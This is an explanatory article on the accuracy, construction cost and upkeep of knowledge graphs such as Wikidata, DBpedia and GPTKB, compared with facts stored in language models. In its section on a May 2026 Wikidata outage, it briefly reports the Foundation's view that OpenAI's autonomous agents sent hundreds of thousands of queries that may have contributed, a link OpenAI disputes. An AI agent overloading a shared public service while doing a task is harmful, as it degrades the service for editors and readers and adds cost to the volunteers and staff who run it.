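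Some values were right when somebody entered them but have since become outdated, for example because a village elected a new mayor or a company moved its head office. If a Wikidata statement has a date qualifier, the reader can see that a population figure is from 2009. Without a date, an old value looks just like a current one. Language models also store outdated facts, and their weights attach no dates to them.

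Faulty imports can spread one mistake over thousands of entries. If a program reads a column of feet as metres, every mountain it imports gets the wrong height. These errors are often easier to repair than an editor's slip, because they follow a pattern and the edit history shows which program made them. DBpedia is particularly prone to them because its software has to interpret tables written for human readers.

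Anyone can edit Wikidata, so it also suffers vandalism. *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues, 2015) reports more than 100,000 cases among the 24 million manual edits made up to then, or about 0.4%. Of these cases, 58% affected names, descriptions and other text, and the rest affected structured content such as the triples themselves. The count is based largely on edits that other editors had undone, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed. Absurd changes to famous entries rarely last long, but a plausible one could remain for years in an entry that few people read.

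### Constraint checks

A constraint is a rule about what the statements for a relation should look like. Software can test millions of statements against such rules without knowing whether any of them is true. Wikidata's editors have attached rules of several kinds to its relations:

- The object must belong to a suitable class, so a place of birth has to be a place.
- The value must have the right format, which catches mistyped catalogue numbers.
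- An entry should have only one value for certain relations, such as date of birth.
- No two entries should share the same identifier in an outside catalogue.

The third rule would probably expose the merged John Smiths, who were born more than twenty years apart, if the import also included the second man's date of birth. The fourth rule catches the opposite mistake, two entries for one person, when both contain that person's number in a library catalogue.

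Wikidata displays rule violations as warnings and generally lets the edit stand. This is sensible because a good entry can break a rule. Reliable sources disagree about when some people, such as Mother Teresa, were born, and an entry that records both dates is better than one that hides the disagreement.

Software can also work out constraints from the data. Zaveri and colleagues used a program to propose rules for DBpedia, for example that a relation allows only one object or that nothing can have that relation to itself. After people reviewed the rules, the program found 222,982 triples that were probably wrong.

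Constraint checks can't detect a false statement that is plausible. If a graph wrongly gives Kraków as Marie Curie's place of birth, the statement passes because the value is a city, the format is right and only one birthplace is listed. The checks are also weakest in the long tail, because they mostly work by finding conflicts between statements, and a village may have only two statements where a well-documented politician has dozens that might contradict a wrong date.

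### What a reference can and can't show

Readers can use a reference to check a statement that has passed the rules. Wikidata's references vary in quality, and many name only the edition of Wikipedia from which a program imported the statement. Such a reference gives no independent evidence for the statement.

References to outside sources are more useful, though far from perfect. In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues (2017) asked paid crowdworkers whether each page in a sample of references supported its statement and whether the page's publisher was authoritative. Of these references, 61% passed both tests. Many of those that failed were links that had stopped working or now led to a different page. The 39% that failed isn't an error rate for the statements, since a true statement can have a dead link.

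A good link doesn't make a statement true, either. The cited page may be wrong, or may have copied the fact from Wikipedia or Wikidata, so that the graph ends up citing its own error. Websites give two dates for Mother Teresa's birth, and an authoritative public source supports each, but at most one can be right. An obscure subject may have only one source, so a reader who follows the link can confirm what the source says but can't check it against another.

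### When the fact is missing

On AA-Omniscience, a graph would score like a model that very often declines to answer. Suppose it holds answers to 40 out of 100 questions and 5% of those answers are wrong. It would return 38 right answers, 2 wrong ones and nothing for the other 60 questions. Its net score would be 36, below those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but its hallucination rate would be only 2 out of 62, or 3%, and 95% of its answers would be right. The example assumes that the software finds the right entry and runs the right query, since a wrong query can return a wrong answer from correct data. It also leaves out questions with "how many" or "most", where a missing entry can change the answer without warning.

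When it lacks a fact, a graph returns nothing by design, however the user phrases the question, whereas a model has to learn when to abstain. If a graph contains an error, such as a wrong birthplace, everyone who queries that version gets the same error until somebody edits it. A reader who spots it can look up its source, see who added it and correct it for all later users, though other graphs and websites that copied it will keep the mistake until they update their copies. A model's wrong answer can't be traced in the same way, and another user who asks about the same person may get a different wrong answer, or the right one.

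## What does it cost to build a knowledge graph?

Writing a statement by hand costs a few dollars, while a language model can now produce one for about a fiftieth of a cent. That price covers only the use of the model. People still have to check how many of the statements are right, and for a collection of 100,000 documents, checking even a small sample can cost several times as much as using the model.

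### Four steps that cost money

The first step is to design a schema with definitions clear enough that different people use each class and relation in the same way. Some builders skip this step and let a language model make up relations as it goes, but then they have more cleaning to do later. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a graph of 101 million triples built this way. The model used 788,000 relation names, including "isA", "instanceOf" and "InstanceOf" for the same relation, and automatic clustering still left 567,000.

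Borrowing a schema takes less work than designing one, but the schema may fit badly. Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026), in *RAGU*, built extraction software around 49 relations that other researchers had chosen for Russian news. When they gave it a sentence about Dennis Ritchie, who created the C programming language, the software linked him to C with the relation WORKS_AS.

The next step is to fill the graph. To import a database, a programmer matches its columns to the schema once, so importing a million rows costs little more than importing a thousand. To extract facts from text, however, a model has to read every document, so the cost grows with the amount of text.

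Then someone has to merge duplicate entries, such as Allianz, Allianz SE and Allianz Group, while keeping apart different things that share a name, such as the city of Munich and the film *Munich*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe one method in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. For each new name, software finds the five most similar entries already in the graph, and a language model checks short descriptions to see whether one of them is the same thing. Without this step, their graph listed 365 members of the eurozone. With it, the graph listed 30, which was nine too many.

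Merging takes a lot of computation because the model has to make many small decisions. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) found in *GPTKB Studio* that building a graph with merging took about eight times as many model calls per triple as building one without it. A small graph about ancient Babylon took 42 minutes to build without merging and almost four and a half hours with it. The model also makes mistakes. Of 61 sampled merges into existing entries, 78% were correct, and most of the errors combined related but distinct things, such as the general term "sun god" and the god Shamash.

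The last step is checking quality, and builders of production graphs set a high standard. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) attributes part of YAGO's success to its accuracy of over 95%, and reports that Google held back Knowledge Vault partly because its accuracy was below 99%.

### What a statement cost before language models

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost per statement for five graphs.

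| Graph | Basis of the estimate | Cost per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Reported total cost | $5.71 |
| Freebase | Editing time at the minimum wage | $2.25 |
| NELL | Software development | 14.25 cents |
| DBpedia | Software development | 1.85 cents |
| YAGO | Software development | 0.83 cents |

Since 1984, specialists on the Cyc project have written down common-sense knowledge in formal logic. Its 21 million assertions cost $120 million, or $5.71 each. Many of them are general rules, which take more thought to write than a fact such as someone's birthplace, so this figure is probably too high for ordinary facts.

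The total cost of Freebase was not known, so Paulheim estimated it from research on how long people had spent editing Wikipedia. He assumed that adding a statement to Freebase took as much work as adding a sentence to Wikipedia, and valued the time at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. This gave a cost of $2.25 per statement, equivalent to nearly 19 minutes of work, and a total of $6.75 billion for 3 billion statements.

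In *Great Innovative Idea* (2018), a short piece that Helen Wright posted on the Computing Community Consortium's blog, Paulheim wrote that he hoped many people would question his assumptions. The Freebase total is the easiest to doubt, because much of the graph was imported in bulk and nobody spent 19 minutes on each imported row. If 90% of the statements were imports at one cent each, the total would be about $700 million and the average about 23 cents. The number of statements is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues counted only 637 million facts in Freebase in 2013, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2.25 each. The $2.25 figure is more useful as a rough cost for a statement that a person researches and types in.

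The estimates for DBpedia and YAGO have the opposite problem. They include the cost of the software but leave out the cost of Wikipedia, where volunteers had already collected the facts. Paulheim put DBpedia's development at $5.1 million, which would pay for about 700,000 hours of editing at the minimum wage. Wikipedia's editors have certainly spent far longer than that. His figures therefore cover only the cost of turning an existing encyclopaedia into triples, and a builder whose facts are not yet in any table or article can expect to pay more.

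The printed DBpedia figure of 1.85 cents also does not match its inputs, since $5.1 million divided by the 400 million statements that Paulheim used is about 1.3 cents. Either figure is less than a hundredth of the Freebase estimate, so the correction makes little difference to the comparison.

The cost per statement also falls as an automatically built graph grows, because the software costs about the same however many triples it produces. Dividing the $5.1 million by the 1.32 billion triples in DBpedia's 2025 release gives about 0.4 cents per triple, although this ignores later work on the software. NELL cost more per statement largely because it produced far fewer of them. The cost per handwritten statement doesn't fall in this way as a graph grows.

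### GPTKB, a graph drawn from a model's memory

GPTKB is a series of graphs whose facts all come from a language model's parametric memory. The researchers start with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and ask the model for triples about him. The model then identifies which objects in those triples are named entities, such as MIT, and the software prompts it for triples about each one. The first version reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three.

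| | First version (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Model fees | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Judged false | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
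| Fees per 1,000 true triples | $0.11 | $0.19 | $0.20 |

The accuracy figures come from samples of 1,000 triples, which a language model compared with web search results. For the first version, the model judged another 61% of triples plausible, meaning that the search results were consistent with them but did not confirm them. The share of correct triples could therefore be far above 31%. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also checked 100 of that version's triples by hand and found 75% correct.

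Much of the improvement probably came from better models. In a comparison using about 20,000 entities per model, Hu and colleagues could confirm 38% of GPT-4o mini's triples and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o. But the figure for version 2.0 may be too high. A human judge found 94.5% of 200 triples from the finished graph true, whereas an earlier manual check of 200 triples from GPT-5.1 found 83.5% true. The earlier judge did not see a description of each subject, which may explain some of the difference.

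Hu and colleagues calculated that a correct triple in the first version cost about 0.01 cents, less than a hundredth of the price with earlier methods. This comparison sets model fees against Paulheim's estimates of the cost of people's work. It leaves out the researchers' own time and the cost of training the model, much as the DBpedia estimate leaves out the cost of producing Wikipedia. The fees are still very low, and they are what someone with access to a model would pay to repeat the work.

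### Why GPTKB is weak on rare facts

A graph made this way can contain only what the model produces when asked, so each failure of encoding or recall leaves a gap. An obscure entity is also left out unless the model first mentions it in a triple about something else. Stuart Woods's *Choke*, for example, would be included only if the model listed it among his books or mentioned it in some other triple. If the model then named Chuck Palahniuk as its author, the graph would store that mistake.

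The model's reversal curse also carries over to the graph. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found that only 16% of the marriages in version 1.5 appeared in both directions. They asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 marriages recorded in only one direction. It gave the right spouse in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made up an answer in the rest. An ordinary graph could fill these gaps with a rule that marriage works both ways, but here the rule would also copy any wrong marriage to the other partner's entry.

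The model also generates entities that don't exist. The first version contains fictional characters called Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI, apparently because the model continued a numbered sequence. Hu and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem. They expect hallucinations to move further into the long tail and remain hard to distinguish from real but obscure entities.

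Ghosh and colleagues, however, sampled triples from version 1.5 at each distance from Vannevar Bush and found that those further out were no less accurate, although fewer of their entities were in Wikidata. Distance is only a rough measure of rarity, and with about 100 triples per step, a drop of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The test also covers only statements the model produced. A model that gives three safe facts about a village and omits thirty others will look accurate but have poor coverage.

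In a sample of 1,000 entities from version 2.0, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, which would be nearly 600,000 in the whole graph. Hu and colleagues verified that 90.5% of the entities missing from Wikidata existed, compared with 96% of a sample of all entities. Some are probably missing because nobody thought they needed an entry, rather than because they are unknown. For example, version 2.0 has 309 separate entries called "Faculty of Law" and 113 called "Terminal 1".

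These entries could be useful suggestions for Wikidata's editors, who would still have to find sources for them. GPTKB lists no sources for its triples, so a reader who doubts a fact about an obscure person has to research it independently.

### Extracting a graph from documents

A model that extracts triples from documents doesn't need to have the facts in its memory, and each triple can keep a reference to its source page. This approach suits a company's files or a local archive, which may never have been in any training text. The best-known software for this is Microsoft's GraphRAG. It splits the documents into chunks, has a model list the entities and relations in each chunk, and then has the model summarize the entities and groups of related entities.

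Comparisons often use the same 11,656 Wikipedia passages, which total about 930,000 words. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) reports how many tokens several systems needed to process them. The table scales these counts to a million words and prices them at GPT-4o mini's July 2026 rates of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

| System | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per million words |
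|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 9.9 million | 3.2 million | $3.42 |
| LightRAG | 74 million | 20 million | $22.85 |
| GraphRAG | 124 million | 39 million | $41.91 |

The prices are approximate because the original token counts come from a different model, which divides text into tokens differently. A million words of this text is about 1.3 million tokens, so GraphRAG's model processes more than 90 times as many tokens as the documents contain, partly because the software resends its instructions with every chunk.

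Chunk size therefore has a large effect on the price. In *The Commercial Tax*, Sanchez and Dehnad (2026) point out that one earlier paper gives two costs for running GraphRAG on this collection, $2.30 with 1,200-token chunks and $24.94 with 150-token chunks, or about $2.50 and $27 per million words. They also found that Microsoft's own GraphRAG paper gives no dollar figure, so a quoted "cost of GraphRAG" means little without the settings.

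Other recent figures are mostly at the lower end of this range. *CausalRAG2* (2026) puts the cost of GraphRAG at $0.0034 per thousand tokens of text, or roughly $4.50 per million words, and its own method at less than half that. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports a cost of €72.26 to process 51 million characters with the extraction tool KGGen, or about €9 per million words.

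Microsoft's *LazyGraphRAG* describes a variant of GraphRAG that costs 0.1% as much to set up as the full version. It saves money by building the graph with simpler software, which picks out noun phrases and records which ones occur together, and using a language model only when a question arrives. The resulting graph would show that "Ritchie" and "Bell Laboratories" appear in the same passage but not how they are related, so it can't replace a database of triples.

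Running a small model on rented hardware can also save money. Komarov and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 documents would cost about $100 with their own 7-billion-parameter model and about $10,000 with GraphRAG and GPT-4o. For the second figure, they price every token as input, although output tokens cost four times as much. If a quarter of the tokens were output, as in the GraphRAG run above, the cost would be about $17,500. The gap is also partly due to the choice of GPT-4o, since GPT-4o mini would do the same work for about a seventeenth of the price.

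### How much of the extraction is wrong?

Published error rates range from about 2% to 23%, largely because researchers count different things as errors. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 extracted triples and found problems with 2.4% of them. 0.65% of the triples had no basis in the text, and most of the other problem triples went slightly beyond what it stated.

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) had two language models check 8,000 triples from a textbook and kept only those that both accepted. This removed 1,843 triples, or 23%. Some of them were probably correct, since one model's mistake was enough to remove a triple, so 23% is better read as the share lost to a strict filter than as an error rate.

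Asking the model to quote its evidence helps with checking, but a real quotation doesn't prove that the triple is right. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), software could not find 0.6% to 1.4% of the quoted passages in the source documents, leaving aside tables and figures. The software compared only the wording, so the Ritchie triple would pass because the sentence about the C programming language exists.

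Extraction also misses facts, and this matters more for rare ones. *KGGen* (2025) tested how many of the facts in 100 articles survived in the extracted graph. KGGen captured 66%, GraphRAG 48% and an older tool, OpenIE, 30%. If a tool has an independent two-in-three chance of catching a fact each time a document states it, it will catch a fact stated in three documents about 96% of the time, but a fact stated in only one about 67% of the time. Newer models may miss fewer facts, but as long as they miss any, facts stated once will be more likely to be lost.

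Small models can also struggle with a fixed schema. Komarov and colleagues compared the relations that models extracted from Russian texts with those that human annotators had marked. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of correct relations that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. Their own model scored 0.35, and five general models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.17 and 0.24. If the graph has to be accurate, saving a few hundred dollars on the model may therefore not be worthwhile.

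### A budget for 100,000 documents

Suppose an archive is building a graph of the people, places and events in its 100,000 documents, each 1,000 words long. The budget below uses HippoRAG 2's token counts for extraction and GPT-4o mini's July 2026 price. It assumes 20 triples per document, or 2 million in total. It also assumes that merging takes two extra model calls per triple, each with 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens, and that staff time costs $40 an hour.

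| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 989 million input and 323 million output tokens | $342 |
| Merging duplicates | 2 billion input and 80 million output tokens | $348 |
| **Model fees** | | **$690** |
| Schema design | 40 hours | $1,600 |
| **Total before human checking** | | **$2,290** |
| Human check of 1,000 triples and 500 merges | 75 hours at 3 minutes each | $3,000 |

OpenAI charges half as much for jobs that can wait, which would reduce the model fees to $345. With GPT-4o, at the June 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the fees would be about $11,500. Even with GPT-4o mini, using as many tokens as GraphRAG did in the comparison above would raise the extraction cost alone to about $4,200. The budget leaves out programming, scanning paper documents, and keeping the graph current and online.

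The size of the sample determines how precisely the archive will know its error rate. If a share $p$ of the triples is correct and people check $n$ of them at random, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 90% of a sample of 1,000 triples are correct, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points. That estimate is for the whole graph, and triples about frequently mentioned people could make up most of the sample. To measure the graph's reliability for people who appear in only one document, the archive would need a separate sample of triples about them. Checking another 1,000 would cost $2,000.

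Checking all 2 million triples would take 100,000 hours and cost $4 million. That is $2 per triple, close to Paulheim's figure of $2.25 per Freebase statement.

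## What does it cost to keep a knowledge graph current and online?

A volunteer can correct a fact in Wikidata in a few minutes, and the correction normally reaches query results within another ten minutes. It can take far longer for someone to notice that a fact has changed, possibly years for an obscure village. Engineers also have to keep the query service running. Its database software has had no major update since about 2015, and heavy automated traffic disrupted the service for almost four days in May 2026.

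### From a village election to a query result

Suppose a village elects a new mayor. An editor who hears about it adds a statement to the village's Wikidata entry naming the new mayor, with a start date and a source, and adds an end date to the old mayor's statement. The editor should also mark the new statement as preferred, because otherwise a simple query will return both mayors. If the new mayor has no entry, the editor has to create one first. With the source at hand, all this might take five minutes.

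In a country with 10,000 municipalities whose mayors serve five years on average, about 2,000 mayors change each year. Updating the entries by hand would take 167 hours, worth about $6,700 at $40 an hour. If the government publishes a list of mayors, a bot can make the same edits for little more than the cost of writing and maintaining the program.

Wikidata publishes the edit immediately. Constraint checks may produce a warning, for example if the item entered as mayor is a building. Other editors may check the source, but they don't have to. Editors can't closely supervise all 123 million entries, since even 25,000 active editors would have nearly 5,000 each.

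Queries can't find the new mayor until the change reaches the Wikidata Query Service, which answers SPARQL queries from the public. Malyshev et al. (2018) explain that Wikidata stores its content as text in an ordinary database, as Wikipedia does, and that this format is poorly suited to complex queries. A separate program therefore copies each change to the query service's servers. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), an entry in the Wikimedia Foundation's bug tracker, data more than ten minutes behind counts as stale, and Wikidata then signals editing bots to slow down.

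| Step | Who or what does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the election | Volunteer, or a bot with an official list | Hours to years |
| Edit the entry | The same volunteer or bot | About five minutes by hand |
| Check the edit | Constraint software, then perhaps other editors | Seconds for the software; people may never check |
| Copy it to the query servers | Updating program | Normally under ten minutes |
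| Answer a query | Query servers | Usually seconds |

If a fact changes every $T$ years on average and the graph takes $d$ years to catch up, the share of such facts that are out of date at any moment is about

$$\text{outdated share} \approx \frac{d}{T},$$

as long as $d$ is smaller than $T$. With five-year terms and an average delay of six months, the graph would have the wrong mayor for 10% of municipalities. If editors took two years to notice changes in little-known villages, the figure for those villages would be 40%. The copying delay hardly matters by comparison, because even a constant delay of 20 hours would leave only about 0.05% of mayors out of date.

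A person's birthplace never changes, so it needs no updating once it is recorded correctly. Entries on dead people and published books therefore need much less updating than entries on villages and companies, however obscure the subject.

### Who runs Wikidata

Volunteers do most of the editing on Wikidata. The Wikimedia Foundation runs the query service, and Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association, runs nearly everything else. Bluerasberry, the Wikidata contributor who described the strain on the system, blames weak community governance for the long delay in replacing the query software, since for years no group said publicly when Wikidata's capacity would grow.

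Money was probably not the main obstacle. One commenter on Bluerasberry's article put the Foundation's net assets and separate endowment at $300 million or more, though that money also has to support Wikipedia and other projects. Another pointed out that essentially two people had developed Blazegraph, the database behind the query service, and that the Foundation could have hired a few programmers to take it over. Two programmers at $200,000 a year each would have cost $4 million over ten years.

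A former member of the Foundation's software team replied that it had initially assigned two people to the query service. They seem to have spent most of their time keeping it running, since one made only 15 changes to Blazegraph's code and the other may have made none.

### A database without developers

The Foundation chose Blazegraph in 2015, when Wikidata was still small, according to BigDATAwire (2025). Amazon hired the Blazegraph team soon afterwards and based a commercial product on the software. Blazegraph is open source, so Wikidata could keep using it, but hardly anyone was left to improve it. The Foundation had already lost its previous choice, a database called Titan, when another company hired Titan's team at about the time of the decision.

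As Wikidata grew, its Blazegraph database became harder to run. In April 2025, a Wikimedia engineer wrote that the database was increasingly unstable and that repairing one earlier corruption had taken about 60 days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

On 20 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation finished splitting Wikidata's query service in two to reduce the load. One part now covers scholarly articles, which make up about a third of Wikidata's items and over half of its triples, and the other covers everything else. The split did not affect editing, so an article and its author can still link to each other. But someone looking for malaria papers by researchers born in Ghana now has to write a query that combines results from both services.

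Bluerasberry considers such queries too difficult in practice, and in February 2026 knew of nobody using the scholarly half. Bluerasberry declares a conflict of interest as a developer of Scholia, a website that builds profiles of researchers and topics from Wikidata's citations. Scholia was among the tools the split affected most. Its team rewrote about 400 queries and moved to the University of Freiburg's copy of the whole graph, which runs on QLever, a newer database.

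### How the limit kept rare facts out

Rare facts mostly reach Wikidata through bulk imports, while volunteers are more likely to add well-known facts by hand, so limits on imports affect rare facts more. Bluerasberry writes that for ten years Wikidata turned away institutions and large contribution projects because its systems could not handle even uploads that would now be considered small. The split was meant to delay a breakdown by about two years, provided the import restrictions stayed in place.

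Adding the roughly 220 million scholarly articles that the Microsoft Academic Graph listed and Wikidata lacks would nearly triple the number of entries in Wikidata. Editors are also discussing whether to import all known proteins and astronomical objects, most of which few people will ever look up.

A faster database would not solve all of these problems. Editors would still have to agree on which things deserve an entry, and someone would have to write and supervise each import. Importing some book catalogues also raises legal questions. Every imported entry that can change adds to the work of keeping the graph current.

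### The planned replacement

The Foundation plans to replace Blazegraph by summer 2027. It narrowed the candidates to QLever and Virtuoso, and Wikidata's *New Database Back End for WDQS* proposes QLever, subject to community comments. Bluerasberry says that either could handle 10 to 100 times as much as Blazegraph.

Some readers doubted that figure. One argued that the published speed tests did not properly reproduce many people sending queries at once while editors kept changing the data. QLever's design might handle rapid changes less well than Blazegraph's. QLever also has only about five regular contributors and depends heavily on one university group, so Wikidata could again end up relying on software that nobody maintains.

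The Foundation's own tests should answer part of the first objection. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Hypothesis WE2.5.1* describes a plan to install both databases in the Foundation's data centre and replay real queries from the public. Before the new system is ready for limited public use, engineers must also prepare monitoring and a way to copy edits into it in real time.

The migration may also create work for people outside the Foundation. Wikidata uses its own variant of SPARQL, so programs that rely on that variant's special features will need changes unless the engineers recreate them. A Foundation employee wrote in a comment under Bluerasberry's article in March 2026 that the migration does not include rejoining the scholarly and main graphs.

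### The outage of May 2026

On 7 May 2026, scrapers (programs that collect website data in bulk) began to overload Wikidata's query service, according to the engineers' account in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). Many users' queries timed out. Blazegraph's protection against excess traffic also rejected requests from the program that copies in new edits, so the query servers fell behind. Wikidata responded to that delay by slowing requests to its main site, including edits, which meant that programs only reading the graph made it harder for other people to update it.

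On Friday 8 May, engineers took the main servers in the affected data centre offline for about an hour to let them catch up. The delay then began to grow again. The engineers limited the heaviest users they could identify, but the problems continued over the weekend. One engineer had a small patch that would exempt the updating program from the traffic limits, but did not want to install it just before the weekend without working out its side effects.

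The engineers had used a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites to decide whom to limit. A scraper that sent 1,000 very demanding queries would appear only about eight times in that sample. On Monday they examined the query service's own logs, found a scraper they had missed and restricted it. Timeouts then returned to their usual level.

According to Novaknown's account of the Foundation's incident report, the outage lasted almost 95 hours, half of all outside requests timed out at its peak, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The emergency limits also caught some legitimate users. Someone looking up a city's newly elected mayor might have received the old mayor's name, with no sign that the data was stale.

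The incident report attributes the overload to scrapers without naming OpenAI. But on 5 October the Foundation announced that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service. In *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, Muncaster (2026) reports that the Foundation believes this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. OpenAI told RIA Novosti (2026), the Russian state news agency, that it had so far found no confirmation of a link. If spread evenly over the outage, 300,000 queries would average less than one a second, so any effect would depend on when the agents sent them and how much work each one required.

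Bots had been having trouble since March. One operator complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that bots were regularly crashing because Wikidata kept returning instructions to wait, and that other editors blamed the bots for obeying them. The trouble began almost exactly when the Wikimedia Foundation switched its main data centre, although the timing does not establish the cause.

### Why crawlers make rare pages expensive

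A crawler, a program that reads websites page by page, costs more to serve than a human reader. The Signpost (2025) explains that Wikimedia's regional data centres keep copies of recently requested pages. People tend to read about the same topics, so a nearby centre can usually supply the page. Crawlers read many pages, including obscure ones that the nearby centre has not stored, so more of their requests go to a core data centre, which uses more resources.

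Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, said in the October statement that automated traffic adds server and staff costs. Staff or volunteers have to work out who is sending it and undo any unwanted edits. She demanded that AI companies at least make their systems easy for non-profit websites to identify, so that each site can choose how to deal with them (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

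A small graph can have the same problem and no team of engineers to deal with it. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a graph that runs on the same editing software as Wikidata. By the end of September 2025, its server, which had two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, was receiving about a million requests a day, or 12 a second. Crawlers followed every link, including those into the long edit histories of single entries. The server slowed down, requests timed out and the operators had to restart it. For an archive that publishes a graph of a few thousand local people, traffic like this could cost more than updating the facts.

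### Google and other company graphs

*Industry-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Noy, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes the graphs of Google, Microsoft, Facebook, eBay and IBM, and lists changing knowledge among their main difficulties. A merger of two companies, for example, is harder to record than a change to a single value, such as a mayor's name, because somebody has to decide whether the result is a new entity or a continuation of one of the old ones, and which facts still apply to it.

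A reader who sees a former mayor listed as the current one in Google's search results can't edit Google's knowledge graph directly. They can report the error through a feedback link on the knowledge panel, which takes less effort than learning to edit Wikidata, but Google decides whether and when to make the change.

Company graphs can also lose their sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Losing A Knowledge Graph Source* reports the closure of the CIA World Factbook, a public reference work on countries. Google had named it, along with Wikipedia and Freebase, as a source for its graph. Google presumably still has the facts it took from the Factbook, but it needs another source to update the ones that change.

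Google also removes entities in bulk. Barnard (2026), in *Google's November Knowledge Graph update dropped 10% of person entities overnight*, found that about a tenth of the people in his tracking data disappeared. Most of those removed were ambiguous or poorly defined, while well-established identities remained. Barnard has a commercial interest in the subject because he designed Kalicube Pro, which Kalicube describes as software for managing how search engines, knowledge graphs and language models present a brand.

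The 10% may not apply to Google's graph as a whole. Kalicube's *Knowledge Graph Sensor*, which regularly measures changes in the graph, follows 6,000 names chosen with an emphasis on the United States. It lists 5 November 2026 as a day of major changes, but this is not independent confirmation of the analysis because both come from Kalicube. The cut of more than three billion entities in June 2025 also rests on the firm's tracking.

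Removing an ambiguous entry can improve a graph if the entry was a duplicate or mixed up two people. But entries for obscure people are also more likely to look ambiguous. If Google removed one of the two John Smiths of Kew because it could not tell them apart, the graph would lose a real person. Outsiders can see that an entry has gone, but they usually can't tell whether its removal corrected an error or lost a real person.

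### Using language models to find outdated facts

A language model cannot know from memory who won an election held after its training. Its memory is also unreliable for filling older gaps. GPT-4.1 supplied the right spouse for only 9% of the half-recorded marriages in GPTKB. To keep a graph current, the model has to read an up-to-date source and compare it with the graph's existing statement.

Having GPT-4o mini read the websites of the 10,000 municipalities once a month would cost about $8 a month at July 2026 prices, assuming each check uses 5,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens. If the websites were current and the model missed nothing, monthly checks would find a change after about two weeks on average, so the outdated share would fall from 10% to just under 1%.

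Mistakes are a bigger problem than the price, because most mayors don't change in any given month. About 167 of the 10,000 municipalities would have a new mayor. If the model wrongly flagged a change in only 1% of the other 9,833, it would produce 98 false alarms, and 37% of its proposed edits would be wrong. Without human checks, the program could add more than 1,000 wrong mayors a year.

Checking all 265 proposals at three minutes each would take about 13 hours and cost $530 a month, or roughly $6,400 a year. That is close to the cost of making the 2,000 edits by hand, but the program also detects the changes. A second automatic check could reduce the bill by discarding proposals whose quoted evidence does not appear on the website or refers to a former mayor.

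The savings would be smallest for the most obscure places. If a village has no website, or has one that nobody updates, the model has no current source to read, so someone who has heard about the election still has to edit the village's entry.

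## What does it cost to change what a language model knows?

Adding a new fact to a language model costs at most a few cents in computing if a developer adds many facts at once. It is harder to make sure that the model uses the new fact wherever it matters and keeps the facts it already had. The best editing methods of 2026 can change thousands of facts in small models, but the edited models still answer most questions that combine a changed fact with another fact incorrectly.

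A developer can train a new model from scratch, continue training the existing one on new text, or fine-tune it on questions and answers about new facts. The developer can also rewrite selected weights directly, or leave them unchanged and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. All five methods require access to the weights, so users of a private model such as GPT-5 have to wait for its developer to update it or use whatever training service the developer offers.

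### The price of a million facts

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Suppose a developer wants to add a million facts to a model with 70 billion parameters, writes each fact in 30 tokens and shows it to the model 100 times. That makes 3 billion tokens, so the number of operations is

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^9) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{21}.$$

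If a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, performs 400 trillion operations a second, the job takes just under 900 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about $2,600, or a quarter of a cent per fact. 64 GPUs could finish it in 14 hours.

This estimate leaves out several costs. The 100 repetitions should vary in wording so that the model can use the facts to answer questions. Having GPT-4o mini write 3 billion tokens of variations would cost $1,800 at its July 2026 price. The developer would also mix in old text to keep the model from forgetting what it knew. With nine tokens of old text for every new one, the computing bill rises tenfold to about $26,000. A hundred repetitions may be too few, and 1,000 would multiply the bill by ten again. Testing, failed runs and any repeat of the training that teaches the model to follow instructions would cost extra.

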